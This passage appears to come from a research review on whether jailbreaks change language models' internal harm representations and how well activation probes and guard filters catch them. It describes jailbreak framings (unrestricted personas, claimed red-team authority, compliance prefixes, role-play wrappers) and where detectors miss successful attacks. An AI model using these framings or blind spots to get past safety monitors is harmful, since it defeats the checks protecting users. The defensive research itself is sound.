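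and scaled both to length one. Here $\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average for harmful answers, $\bar{h}_{\text{benign}}$ the average for ordinary answers, and $\bar{h}_{\text{refusal}}$ the average for refusals.

On both models, replies to DAN and PAIR prompts had strong harmfulness readings and clustered with replies to plain harmful prompts, even though the PAIR prompts themselves had read as harmless on Llama. Replies to CodeAttack had weaker readings but were still distinguishable from ordinary replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content while generating it, even when it failed to detect harm in the request.

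Their plots favor this conclusion somewhat, since they show each category of reply at the token where its signal peaks. A model can also recognise that a reply is harmful without changing its view of the request. Once it has written three steps for stealing a tiger, those steps are part of its input, and its activations can register harm in them even if the original question still looks innocent. A detector that reads the reply could still use this signal, but the signal doesn't show that the model corrected its earlier mistake.

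The refusal readings are stranger. Replies to DAN and PAIR also scored high on the refusal direction, although the model was complying. Chua and colleagues take this as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the course of the reply. But they built that direction by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so harmful answers ought to score low on it. On Qwen the two reply directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, which makes it hard to say which of them a reply is activating. (On Llama the figure is 0.27.)

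HARC itself, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method based on these findings. It penalises the model when a harmful prompt has a low reading on either direction, and when a harmless prompt has a positive one. For a harmful prompt, the penalty at a chosen layer is

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the prompt's activations and the two directions, and $m$ is 0.5. The training applies the same penalty to the reply. It also includes refusals to imitate and a term that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

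After this training, DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests, while CodeAttack prompts stayed with the harmless ones. The training set contained none of the PAIR test prompts, so the PAIR rewrites still contained enough evidence of harm for a modestly retrained model to detect, even though the original harmfulness direction did not capture it.

Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o score the replies to 100 requests per attack from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B, the method lowered the average score from 0.470 to 0.060 on PAIR but only from 0.350 to 0.290 on CodeAttack. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it lowered the average on PAIR from 0.785 to 0.008.

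These gains don't confirm the account of how the attacks work, because ordinary training on refusals, with no reference to either direction, brought the smaller Llama down to 0.047 on PAIR. HARC's advantage was on harmless but alarming-sounding questions. The model refused only 3.5% of them, compared with 23.9% after the ordinary training and 10.9% before either. Someone with access to the weights can undo HARC's protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

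### When acceptance looks like perceived harmlessness

According to He and colleagues, two earlier papers, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* and Lin and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), found that jailbreaks shift activations from the region of harmful requests towards the region of safe ones. These findings suggest a simpler picture, in which a jailbreak leads the model to classify the request as safe.

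Zhao and colleagues object to this inference when the activations come from the end of the template, as they do in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Researchers compare the average activation for harmful requests, nearly all of which the model refuses, with the average for harmless requests, nearly all of which it accepts, so the difference mixes harm with refusal. Successful jailbreaks are by definition requests that the model accepted. If the activation at the end of the template mainly encodes whether the model will accept the request, all successful jailbreaks will look harmless there, including any whose harm the model fully represents.

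JailbreakScope may have the same problem. He et al. trained three types of probe on the last token of the prompt and applied them to seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. In Llama 2 7B, the probes rated three attacks as safe at every layer: DeepInception (the nested fiction), CodeChameleon (a code disguise) and ReNeLLM (which rewords the request and nests it inside another task). They rated PAIR and AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts by trial and selection, as safe in the early layers and harmful in the final ones. He et al. conclude that jailbreaks deceive the model's perception of harm, some more thoroughly than others.

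He et al. translated the probe directions into words from the model's vocabulary to check that the probes had found something related to safety. For two of the three probe types, the safe end gave words such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end gave "cannot" and "Sorry". He et al. treat this as confirmation. But replies open with words like these, so the probes may be detecting whether the model is about to comply. In that case, the DeepInception result would show only that the model was going to go along with the fiction.

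The early-layer result is also less informative than it looks, because the probes become accurate on plain requests only from around layer 10, roughly where they stop classifying the attacks as uniformly safe. The effect of the fictional framing varies between models too. DeepInception cut the refusal head's activity to 10% of its normal level in Llama 2 7B, but in the 13B version, it cut the activity of the corresponding head that He and colleagues identified only to 70%.

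### Harmful and harmless requests in the same role-play

A better comparison puts a harmful request and a harmless one in the same framing. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) did this with four role-play wrappers: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) and historical case analysis. Each wrapper includes a persona, a scenario, and a final set of tasks and rules. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart with the same topic and form. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and the collection of requests, and an average of between 0% and 10.4% with one.

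They measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survives the wrapper. If $r$ is the difference between the two average activations without the wrapper, and $\delta$ is the difference with it, the surviving share is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the whole difference survives along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it does.

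When a wrapper turned a refusal of an AdvBench request into an answer, the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B still distinguished harmful from harmless requests at the tokens of the request, but most of that distinction was gone at the template tokens that open the reply. The share that remained was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request tokens and between 0.09 and 0.14 at the template tokens. When the model refused despite the wrapper, the share at the template tokens was higher, between 0.26 and 0.30.

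This is the most direct evidence about role-play, and it weighs against misjudgment, but less strongly than it first appears. Attention can't reach later tokens, so the tokens of the request carry no information about the tasks and rules that follow them. The high share at the request therefore doesn't show whether those instructions changed the model's view. This limitation matters because adding the instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average.

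The other reason is that a probe can miss a harmful request even when the difference survives. Suppose plain harmful requests score 6 on average and plain harmless ones score 1, with a threshold of 3.5. A wrapper lowers these averages to 3 and −1. The difference shrinks from 5 to 4, so 80% of it survives, but the average harmful request is now below the threshold and the probe misses it.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the change at the opening of the reply matters. Adding the missing difference back to those tokens raised refusals to 100% at the best settings, but they tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the difference. In a related test on new requests, reversing the effect of the scenario also made Llama refuse 33.5 percentage points more of the harmless requests, and Gemma 87.4 points more. The edits seem to restore sensitivity to harm less than they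 restore a general tendency to refuse, which fits the idea that the end of the template mainly encodes acceptance.

The Llama and Qwen results have a design flaw, because the plain prompts included a short system message and the wrapped prompts did not. Gemma had no system message with either kind of prompt and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the opening of the reply.

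Models' written reasoning also provides some evidence that they can recognize harm without refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-Doing* by Qin and colleagues (2026), which reports that models sometimes comply with harmful role-play even when their reasoning acknowledges the risk.

### What researchers have measured for each framing

None of these experiments isolates a claim of authority. The military and red-team wrappers imply permission, but they also assign a persona and dictate the form of the answer. A clean test would take a question about how thieves might steal a tiger from a zoo and compare the activations at the end of the request with and without the added sentence "I audit security for this zoo". The experiments don't isolate hypothetical framing either, and the only clear example of it is one of the persuasive rewrites by Zhao and colleagues. Chua and colleagues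 cite work that found separate components for role-play and hypothetical framing within the space that governs refusal, but a component of refusal doesn't necessarily affect the model's view of harm.

Zhao and colleagues also used their direct question about harm only on plain requests, so their jailbreak results are based entirely on the position of activations. The last column below therefore describes that position, and each entry depends on where the researchers read the activations.

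| Framing | Measurement | Models | Did the harm reading change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Nested story, last token of the prompt (He and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | Read as safe at every layer, but this may reflect acceptance |
| Hypothetical | Not isolated; appears within persuasion (Zhao and colleagues) | None separately | Unknown |
| Claimed authority | Not isolated; implied in role-play wrappers (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B | Unknown for authority alone; across all four wrappers, 0.75 to 0.80 of the harmful–harmless difference survived at the request |
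| Persona | DAN (Chua and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Mostly no |
| Persona | Jailbreak templates (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | No on both Llama models; yes for almost half of the prompts on Qwen2 |
| Persuasion | Persuasive rewrites (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | Yes for 58%, 35% and 25% of successful prompts |
| Repeated rewriting | PAIR (Chua and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Yes on Llama; conflicting accounts for Qwen |
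| Code | CodeAttack (Chua and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Yes, close to harmless prompts on both |

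## Do probes miss the attacks that succeed more often than the attacks that fail?

In the closest thing to a direct test, probes do miss successful attacks more often than failed ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a score that separates harmful from harmless requests well on Llama 3.1 8B. The score rated the jailbreaks that worked as less harmful than the ones that failed, and a filter built on it let 23 of 27 working jailbreaks through. A score that inherited Llama's own misjudgments of harm would show this pattern. But scores computed from other models' internals had the same fault, so much of it probably has a cause that isn't specific to Llama.

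### Harmful intent and realised success

Whether a prompt asks for something harmful depends only on the prompt, but whether it gets a harmful reply also depends on the model that receives it, how the software picks each token, and who grades the reply. If two models receive the same heist-novel prompt, one may write out the tiger theft while the other refuses. The harmful intent is the same, but the attack is a realised success only on the model that complies.

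Most tests of probes measure how well they detect harmful intent. If 20 of 100 harmful prompts get a harmful reply, a probe that catches only the other 80 has a detection rate of 80% but prevents no harm. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a rewritten prompt as a successful attack only if it passed the probe and also got a harmful reply.

Lin and colleagues proposed that attacks succeed by making a harmful prompt's activations look harmless. If so, a harm probe should give successful attacks lower scores than failed ones. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* offers less support for this prediction. It found that distracting text and poems lowered the harmfulness reading the most but weren't the jailbreaks with the highest success rates.

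### The matched design

Luo and colleagues started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. They put each goal to the model twice, once plainly and once inside a framing, which gave 400 prompts. Each goal got one of five fixed templates:

- a role-play in which the model is an unrestricted expert
- a claim that an authorised red-team test overrides its usual refusals
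- a request to simulate a hypothetical assistant with no filters
- an opening sentence of compliance for the model to continue
- a research pretext that asks for full technical detail

Harmful and harmless goals got the same templates in equal numbers, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognising the framing. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the prompts, and Llama Guard 3 graded the replies to the harmful goals.

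The score uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, so it is not an ordinary activation probe. Luo and colleagues insert three learned vectors at a fixed place near the system message and measure how strongly the final token of the prompt attends to them in 20 attention heads. Because the place is fixed, a framing can't change the score merely by changing where the detector takes its reading. A set of decision trees, trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from another collection, BeaverTails, converts these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. On held-out BeaverTails prompts, the score had an AUROC of 0.985. The model wrote all the graded replies without the inserted vectors.

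### Successful attacks look safer

Framing made harmful requests more likely to get a harmful reply and harder to detect with the score. The share of harmful goals that got a harmful reply rose from 0.05 to 0.27, while the score's AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

The framings lowered the scores of harmful requests specifically. Let $\mu_{hw}$ be the average score, where $h$ is 1 for a harmful goal and $w$ is 1 for a framed prompt. The difference between the effect of framing on harmful goals and its effect on harmless ones is

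$$\tau_{HW} = (\mu_{11} - \mu_{10}) - (\mu_{01} - \mu_{00}) = -0.257$$

The two effects average −0.094. Together, these figures imply that framing lowered the average harmful score by about 0.22 and raised the average harmless score by about 0.03.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the score separated successful attacks from failed ones by comparing the 27 framed harmful prompts that succeeded with the 73 that failed. The AUROC was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), meaning that the successful attack had the higher score in only about 434 of the 1,971 pairs of one successful and one failed attack. Sampling five new replies per prompt gave AUROCs between 0.202 and 0.252, so the tendency of successful attacks to score lower doesn't depend on one set of replies.

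The result also held with a different grader. Qwen3 14B accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the AUROC remained 0.220. This check is important because graders can disagree widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks written in low-resource languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when replies were searched for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model graded them against a rubric. Luo and colleagues did not have humans check their labels.

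The experiment had too few successes to show which framings cause the problem. Three of the five framings had only two successes each, so there is no usable figure for fiction or authority alone. Some of the reversal also comes from differences between framings, since framings with lower average scores tended to succeed more often. After Luo and colleagues adjusted for each framing's average, the AUROC rose to 0.333, still clearly below chance.

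Stronger attacks gave mixed results. On Llama, with Llama Guard as the grader, the AUROC was 0.19 for GCG, which searches for a gibberish suffix, and 0.20 for AutoDAN. It was close to chance for PAIR (0.48) and for many-shot jailbreaking (0.48), which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. No interval was entirely above chance under either grader. Because the results reuse the same goals, they overlap so much that Luo and colleagues estimate their 23 combinations of attack, model and grader contain about as much information as 2.5 independent ones.

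### Persuasion, mild requests or refusal

If framings make Llama misjudge harmful requests as harmless, the attacks that lower the score the most should succeed the most, but they are only slightly more likely to succeed. Among the 95 harmful goals that failed when put plainly, 23 succeeded with a framing. These 23 tended to have lower framed scores than the rest, with an AUROC of 0.254. The change in score between the plain and framed versions gave an AUROC of 0.421, much closer to the 0.5 expected by chance.

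The reversal was also present before any framing. Llama gave a harmful reply to five of the plain harmful requests, and the AUROC for these was 0.128. So Llama may answer requests that look mild, and the score may be low on those same requests with or without a story. Some of them might really be milder, in which case the low score isn't a mistake.

GCG has one of the strongest reversals, and this explanation fits it better than persuasion does. GCG adds a suffix to the request without rewording it, and Zhao and colleagues found that suffixes rarely changed how harmful the model judged the request to be. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, GCG raised the success rate only from 0.11 to 0.17, so most of its successes may be requests that Llama would have answered anyway.

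Mild requests can't be the whole explanation, though. A lower framed score still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the plain score, the plain outcome and the framing. The change in score under framing therefore seems to be related to compliance, and not only because some goals were always likely to work.

That something could be a change in refusal. The score depends on what the final token of the chat template attends to, and activations at that token can reflect refusal more than harm. Successful attacks would then score low because Llama was about to comply, even if it still represented the request as harmful.

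Another detector tested makes this possibility more concrete. It compares the model's internal tendency towards refusal words with its tendency towards agreement words at the last token, and its AUROC for success was 0.248. Such a detector should rank successful attacks low because the model doesn't refuse them. The result would be the same whether or not Llama had misjudged the harm.

Luo and colleagues ruled out the possibility that longer prompts reversed the ranking simply by spreading attention over more tokens. Attention weights add up to one, so a longer prompt leaves less attention for any fixed group of tokens, and the share going to the system region did fall from 0.383 to 0.225. But the ranking stayed reversed when they divided by this share, and a detector that inserted no vectors also produced a reversed ranking, with an AUROC of 0.149. They hypothesize that framings weaken the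 features that the score uses and separately change the processes that control compliance.

### What the filter stops

Luo and colleagues tested the score as a filter at two thresholds, one meant to block 5% of harmless BeaverTails prompts and the other 10%. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | No filter | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on held-out harmless prompts | 0% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
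| Failed attacks blocked, of 73 | 0 | 31 (42.5%) | 59 (80.8%) |
| Successful attacks blocked, of 27 | 0 | 4 (14.8%) | 8 (29.6%) |
| Successful attacks that pass | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Success rate among attacks that pass | 27% | 35% | 58% |

The filter reduces the number of harmful replies from 27 to 23 and then to 19, even though the success rate in the last row rises. The rate rises because the filter removes so many failed attacks from the total. Random blocking would stop about 1.5 of the 27 successful attacks if it blocked the same 5.7% of harmless prompts, whereas the filter stops 4. Blocking the failed attacks doesn't affect legitimate users, because those prompts were harmful too.

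The filter gives much less protection than its detection rate suggests. At the 5% threshold, it blocks 35 of the 100 attacks, but only 4 of the 27 that would have worked. If it blocked those 27 at its overall rate, it would stop about 9 of them.

Luo and colleagues also estimated why the 23 successful attacks got through. At the stricter threshold, they attribute 53% of the leakage to requests that the filter would have missed even without a framing, 23% to the framings lowering scores in general, and 24%, or about five attacks, to the reversed ranking. At the 10% threshold, the reversed ranking's share rose to 53%. So at the stricter threshold, more than half of the leakage comes from the filter's ordinary weakness at detecting these requests, which doesn't depend on the model being persuaded.

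Deployed systems often tolerate fewer false alarms than either threshold allows. When Luo and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%, the filter blocked none of the JailbreakBench prompts. They attribute this to a difference in the scale of scores between BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. They report that when they set the threshold on matching harmless prompts, the filter blocked some attacks again, and still blocked failed attacks more often than successful ones.

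### Llama Guard on the same prompts

Luo and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3 on the prompts, before any reply existed. It probably caught every successful attack, even though its AUROC for success was 0.507, which is close to chance.

The reason is that they used Llama Guard's yes/no flag, which can't rank two prompts that it flags. With ties counting half, the AUROC of a yes/no flag is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f_{\text{success}} - f_{\text{fail}}}{2}$$

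where each $f$ is the share of that group that the guard flags. A guard that flags everything scores exactly 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing. The value of 0.507 and its very narrow interval, 0.500 to 0.521, fit a guard that flagged all 27 successful attacks and 72 of the 73 failures.

Llama Guard's flag had an AUROC of 0.840 for harmful intent on framed prompts, so by the same formula, the shares of harmful and harmless prompts that it flagged differed by 0.68. If it flagged 99 of the 100 harmful prompts, it also flagged 31 of the 100 harmless ones. The filter based on internal scores caught 4 of the 27 successful attacks at a threshold that blocked 5.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. Llama Guard caught far more of these attacks, but at a false alarm rate that few operators would accept. The figures don't show how many the filter would catch at a similar false alarm rate.

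WildJailbreak is a collection of more varied jailbreaks. On 350 of its prompts, 133 of which succeeded, the internal score had an AUROC of 0.359 for success and Llama Guard had 0.625. If this is again the yes/no flag, Llama Guard flagged successful attacks 25 percentage points more often than failed ones. But Llama Guard also graded the replies, which could inflate its result. If it misses harm on some topic, it may pass a prompt on that topic and also label the harmful reply safe, so the attack would count as a failure.

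A separate experiment found that text-only detectors missed successful attacks about as often as failed ones. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested 210 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document that the model has been asked to process. Depending on the detector and the target model, 38% to 44% of the injections that the two larger detectors missed worked, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. These detectors missed more than half of the injections, so a detector that catches successful attacks as often as failed ones doesn't necessarily protect the model.

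### Scores from one model, replies from another

A misjudgment peculiar to Llama should mislead a score based on Llama's internals more than a score based on another model's. Luo and colleagues trained separate scores on the internals of Llama, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, then used each one to rank the successes against all three models. The AUROCs for the 100 framed harmful prompts were as follows:

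| Internals used for the score | Llama's replies | Mistral's replies | Qwen's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
| Qwen | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |
| Successful attacks, of 100 | 27 | 70 | 10 |

On Llama's replies, the score from Qwen's internals ranked the successful attacks even lower than Llama's own score did, and Mistral's was only slightly better. Qwen did not generate these replies, so a failure inside Llama can't have lowered Qwen's score.

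Comparing single cells can mislead, because Qwen's score has the lowest value in every column and may just be the worst at this task. The three cells in which a model's own internals rank attacks on that model average 0.256, and the six mixed cells average 0.282. Each score and each set of replies has equal weight in both averages, so a generally poor score or an easy target affects both equally. The gap of 0.026 is in the direction expected if probes inherit a model's misjudgments, but it is small compared with the intervals around the individual values, which extend at least 0.05 and often more than 0.1 to each side.

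The successes in the Mistral column provide almost no evidence about what a framing does, because Mistral complied with 68 of the harmful requests when they were plain and 70 when they had a framing. Only 10 attacks succeeded on Qwen.

The swap doesn't rule out a misjudgment that all three models share, although their scores are only moderately correlated (0.42 to 0.54). A probe on any of them would inherit such an error. The swap also can't distinguish a shared mistake from requests that really are mild. But it is evidence against the narrower claim that the probe fails because it reads the particular model under attack.

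### Ordinary activation probes

Results from attention scores may not apply to a linear probe on activations. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested both kinds of detector on newer and larger models, but with prompt injections instead of harmful requests. Using 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless controls, they measured how well each detector separated successful and failed injections from the controls.

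| Detector | Qwen3.6 35B: successful / failed | Gemma 4 26B: successful / failed |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |

PIShield is a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. It missed successful injections much more often than failed ones, and Luo and colleagues' score showed the same pattern with jailbreaks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise and reject a blatant injection, while a subtle one may be harder to recognise and more effective.

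But the exposure probe, also a linear probe on activations before the reply, detected successful injections better than failed ones. Its training labels record whether the model has just encountered an injection, which is close to what PIShield's labels record. So training a probe to detect attacks doesn't by itself make it detect failed attacks better than successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction, had the widest margin in favour of successful attacks on both models, so attention-based detectors don't all do better on failed attacks either.

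These gaps may come partly from how Gupta and Tembey chose the attacks. To get more successes, they replaced some failed injections with versions that added a sentence declaring the hidden instruction authoritative, and these versions account for 234 of Gemma's 569 successes. A detector might respond to the added sentence rather than to whether the attack succeeded.

*MechAudit-40* suggests that detecting an attack is little evidence of whether it worked, which is a weaker conclusion than a reversal. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied 40 kinds of attack to five models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Their activation-based detector separated attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, even for kinds of attack left out of its training data. They conclude that such a detector shows whether a model has been exposed to an attack, not whether the attack compromised it.

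### Training on success instead of harm

Changing the labels can fix the ranking only if the model's internals contain some sign of which attacks will work. Luo and colleagues tested this by training a new classifier on the same attention measurements, using whether each attack succeeded as the label. On framed harmful prompts with goals left out of its training data, its AUROC for success was 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the score trained on harm.

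Some of this could come from the classifier learning which framings tend to work, but a baseline that used each framing's success rate scored 0.156 lower. The classifier also scored 0.875 on a framing absent from its training data. On the WildJailbreak prompts it scored 0.725, not far above the 0.651 of a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

The gain over the harm score could be large in practice. When each method blocked 35 of 100 attacks, about 4 of the 65 admitted attacks (6.2%) succeeded with the classifier, compared with 23 with the harm score. But this comparison includes no harmless prompts. The classifier learned to distinguish harmful requests that Llama answers from ones it refuses, and Llama answers most harmless requests too. A filter that used only this classifier might block harmless requests, so it would also need a way to detect harm.

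For the same reason, the result doesn't show that Llama internally represented the successful attacks as harmful. The classifier may instead be detecting that Llama is about to comply. The result does show that the harm score leaves useful information about success unused. It also depends on the grader. When the labels came from Qwen3, which counted 14 successes, the AUROC fell to 0.883, and Luo and colleagues could no longer tell whether the classifier had learned anything beyond the success rate of each framing.

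A larger experiment suggests that success probes can fail badly on unfamiliar attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, collecting 10,800 jailbreak attempts. For each of five models, they trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included every attack method, accuracy was above 80% on three of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and at least about 70% on the other two.

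They then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time. Linear probes averaged 0.62 accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.47 on Gemma 7B and 0.41 on Qwen2.5 7B, but still averaged 0.79 on Ministral 8B, which had little safety training. More complex probes had the same difficulty, and accuracy on individual methods often fell below chance.

The probes had still learned something that affects the model's behaviour. When Kirch and colleagues used a small neural-network probe to push activations towards predicted attack success, average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21.0% to 41.0%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 4.8%. They conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, so a probe trained on some attacks may never learn the features that others use.

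Kirch and colleagues' test was harder than Luo and colleagues' test on new framings, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the 0.875 obtained there. Luo and colleagues' five templates each put a short piece of prose around an unchanged request, while Kirch and colleagues' methods include long runs of example dialogues and text with digits in place of letters. Kirch and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, which can fall below chance when a new attack shifts all the scores, even if the successful attempts still rank highest. Together, the results suggest that a probe trained on attack success could help against variants of attacks the developer has already collected, but they give much less reason to trust it on a new method.

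## Could a probe miss an attack for reasons of its own?

A probe can miss a harmful request that the model judges correctly, even when there is no jailbreak. Probes trained on one collection of harmful requests have missed most of the plain requests in another, although the models they protected labelled nearly all of those requests correctly when asked. Most of these misses were therefore not inherited from the model. It is harder to say how many misses on framed requests happen this way, because researchers have rarely compared the probe's output with the model's own judgment of the same request.

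### Plain requests that probes miss

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last layer's activation at the prompt's final token. Their harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and their harmful examples came from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were right at least 98.8% of the time.

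The probes did far worse on harmful requests from other collections, catching between 0% and 30.5% of those in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They still classified most instructions from a new harmless collection as harmless, so their classifications hadn't become random.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models to classify the requests themselves:

| HarmBench requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 14B |
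|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels as harmful when asked | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Better of the two probes catches | 29.0% | 29.5% | 30.5% |

These are overall rates, but they still limit how many of the misses could be inherited. Llama mislabelled 0.5% of the requests, while its probe missed 71%. Even if the probe missed every request that Llama mislabelled, Llama was right about more than 99% of the probe's misses. The same calculation gives at least 97% for Gemma and 94% for Qwen. Asking the models to judge the requests may have made them more careful, but the requests were blunt, with no framing to disguise the harm.

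The probes may have learned the form of the requests instead of the harm in them. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe could separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca almost perfectly by recognising questions, and it would then classify nearly everything in AdvBench as harmless. This would explain why some detection rates were close to zero.

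### The same form without the harm

Wang and colleagues tested whether form matters by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned versions, depending on the model and the collections.

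GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench requests so they no longer had their original form. The false alarm rate fell from 63.5–79.4% to 0–17.3%. Both versions were harmless, so the difference must come from how they were written.

The rewording may have changed more than form, though. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for replacements that resembled the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". Some cleaned requests were probably close to nonsense, and the rewording might have fixed that. They also reworded only harmless requests, so the experiment explains false alarms better than it explains misses. A more direct test would be to reword the harmful originals and count how many the probe still caught.

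Individual words also trigger the probes. In XSTest, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts, which are innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Two further comparisons suggest that these probes made little use of the model's judgment. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94.2% to 97.9% accurate on familiar collections. The probes also transferred about as badly on base models, which have had no safety training, as on chat models. They caught 33.1% to 46.7% of AdvBench on the base models and 34.2% to 43.4% on the chat models. If the probes relied on an assessment of harm that safety training had improved, we would expect them to do clearly better on the chat models.

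Wang and colleagues give another reason to suspect that the probes rely on surface cues. A classifier using only counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar collections. A detector can therefore pass the test without understanding harm, although this doesn't show that the probes passed it that way.

Training on a single harmful collection probably explains much of the collapse's size. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear probes on 18 collections of attacks and harmful requests, leaving out one collection at a time. The usual method, testing on new prompts from familiar collections, overestimated AUROC by 8.4 percentage points. For individual collections, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1% to 25%. This error is serious, but much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found.

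### Framed requests at the last token

*Before the Last Token* is more relevant to jailbreaks. In that paper, final-token probes missed many SORRY-Bench requests inside jailbreak templates. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safeguard in which a second component steers the model towards refusal only if the probe flags the request.

The study trained its probes only on plain prompts and tested them on both the plain requests and 900 framed versions of them. It also tested a second detector, a sequence model that reads every token of the user's text.

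| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught at the last token | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Framed requests caught at the last token | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest false alarms at the last token | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Framed requests caught by the sequence model | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| XSTest false alarms from the sequence model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

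A miss at the last token doesn't show that the harm is absent from the activations. The earlier tokens have activations of their own, and even the last activation contains far more than the probe reads. The probe's first step reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to 64. For any direction $d$ in activation space, the share that survives this step is

$$E_W(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_W d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

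where $\Pi_W$ keeps only the part of $d$ that the probe can read. The share was between 9.0% and 12.6% for the direction separating harmful from harmless training prompts. It was only 2.4% to 3.5% for the direction separating missed jailbreaks from harmless training prompts. A random direction would average 64/4,096, or about 1.6%, so the probe was nearly blind to whatever set the missed jailbreaks apart.

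The missed jailbreaks were long templates and the harmless prompts were plain, so much of the difference between their average activations could represent the template rather than harm. Increasing the number of values the probe keeps from 64 to 1,024 raised detection by 5.8 percentage points on Llama and 0.7 on Mistral, but lowered it by 7.9 on OLMo. Nothing in training on plain prompts alone would lead a probe to learn the directions that matter inside a template, even if it could read more directions.

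The study also ran the probe on earlier tokens. The study could find the original request word for word in 87 of Llama's 250 missed prompts, 65 of Mistral's 118 and 127 of OLMo's 328. In all of these, the probe's highest score within the request was above the threshold, but its score at the last token was below it. On Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 and the final score 0.174. The study concludes that evidence of harm was visible at the request and had faded by the last token.

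These scores are weaker evidence than they seem because harmless XSTest prompts on Llama also had an average highest score of 0.998. A rule that flagged a prompt whenever any token scored above the threshold caught every jailbreak but also flagged every XSTest prompt. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so a high score in the middle of a prompt may mean very little.

The sequence model makes a better case. It fits one statistical model to the way activations change from token to token in harmful training prompts, and another to harmless ones. (Both are hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states.) The score measures which of the two makes the new prompt more likely:

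$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\right]$$

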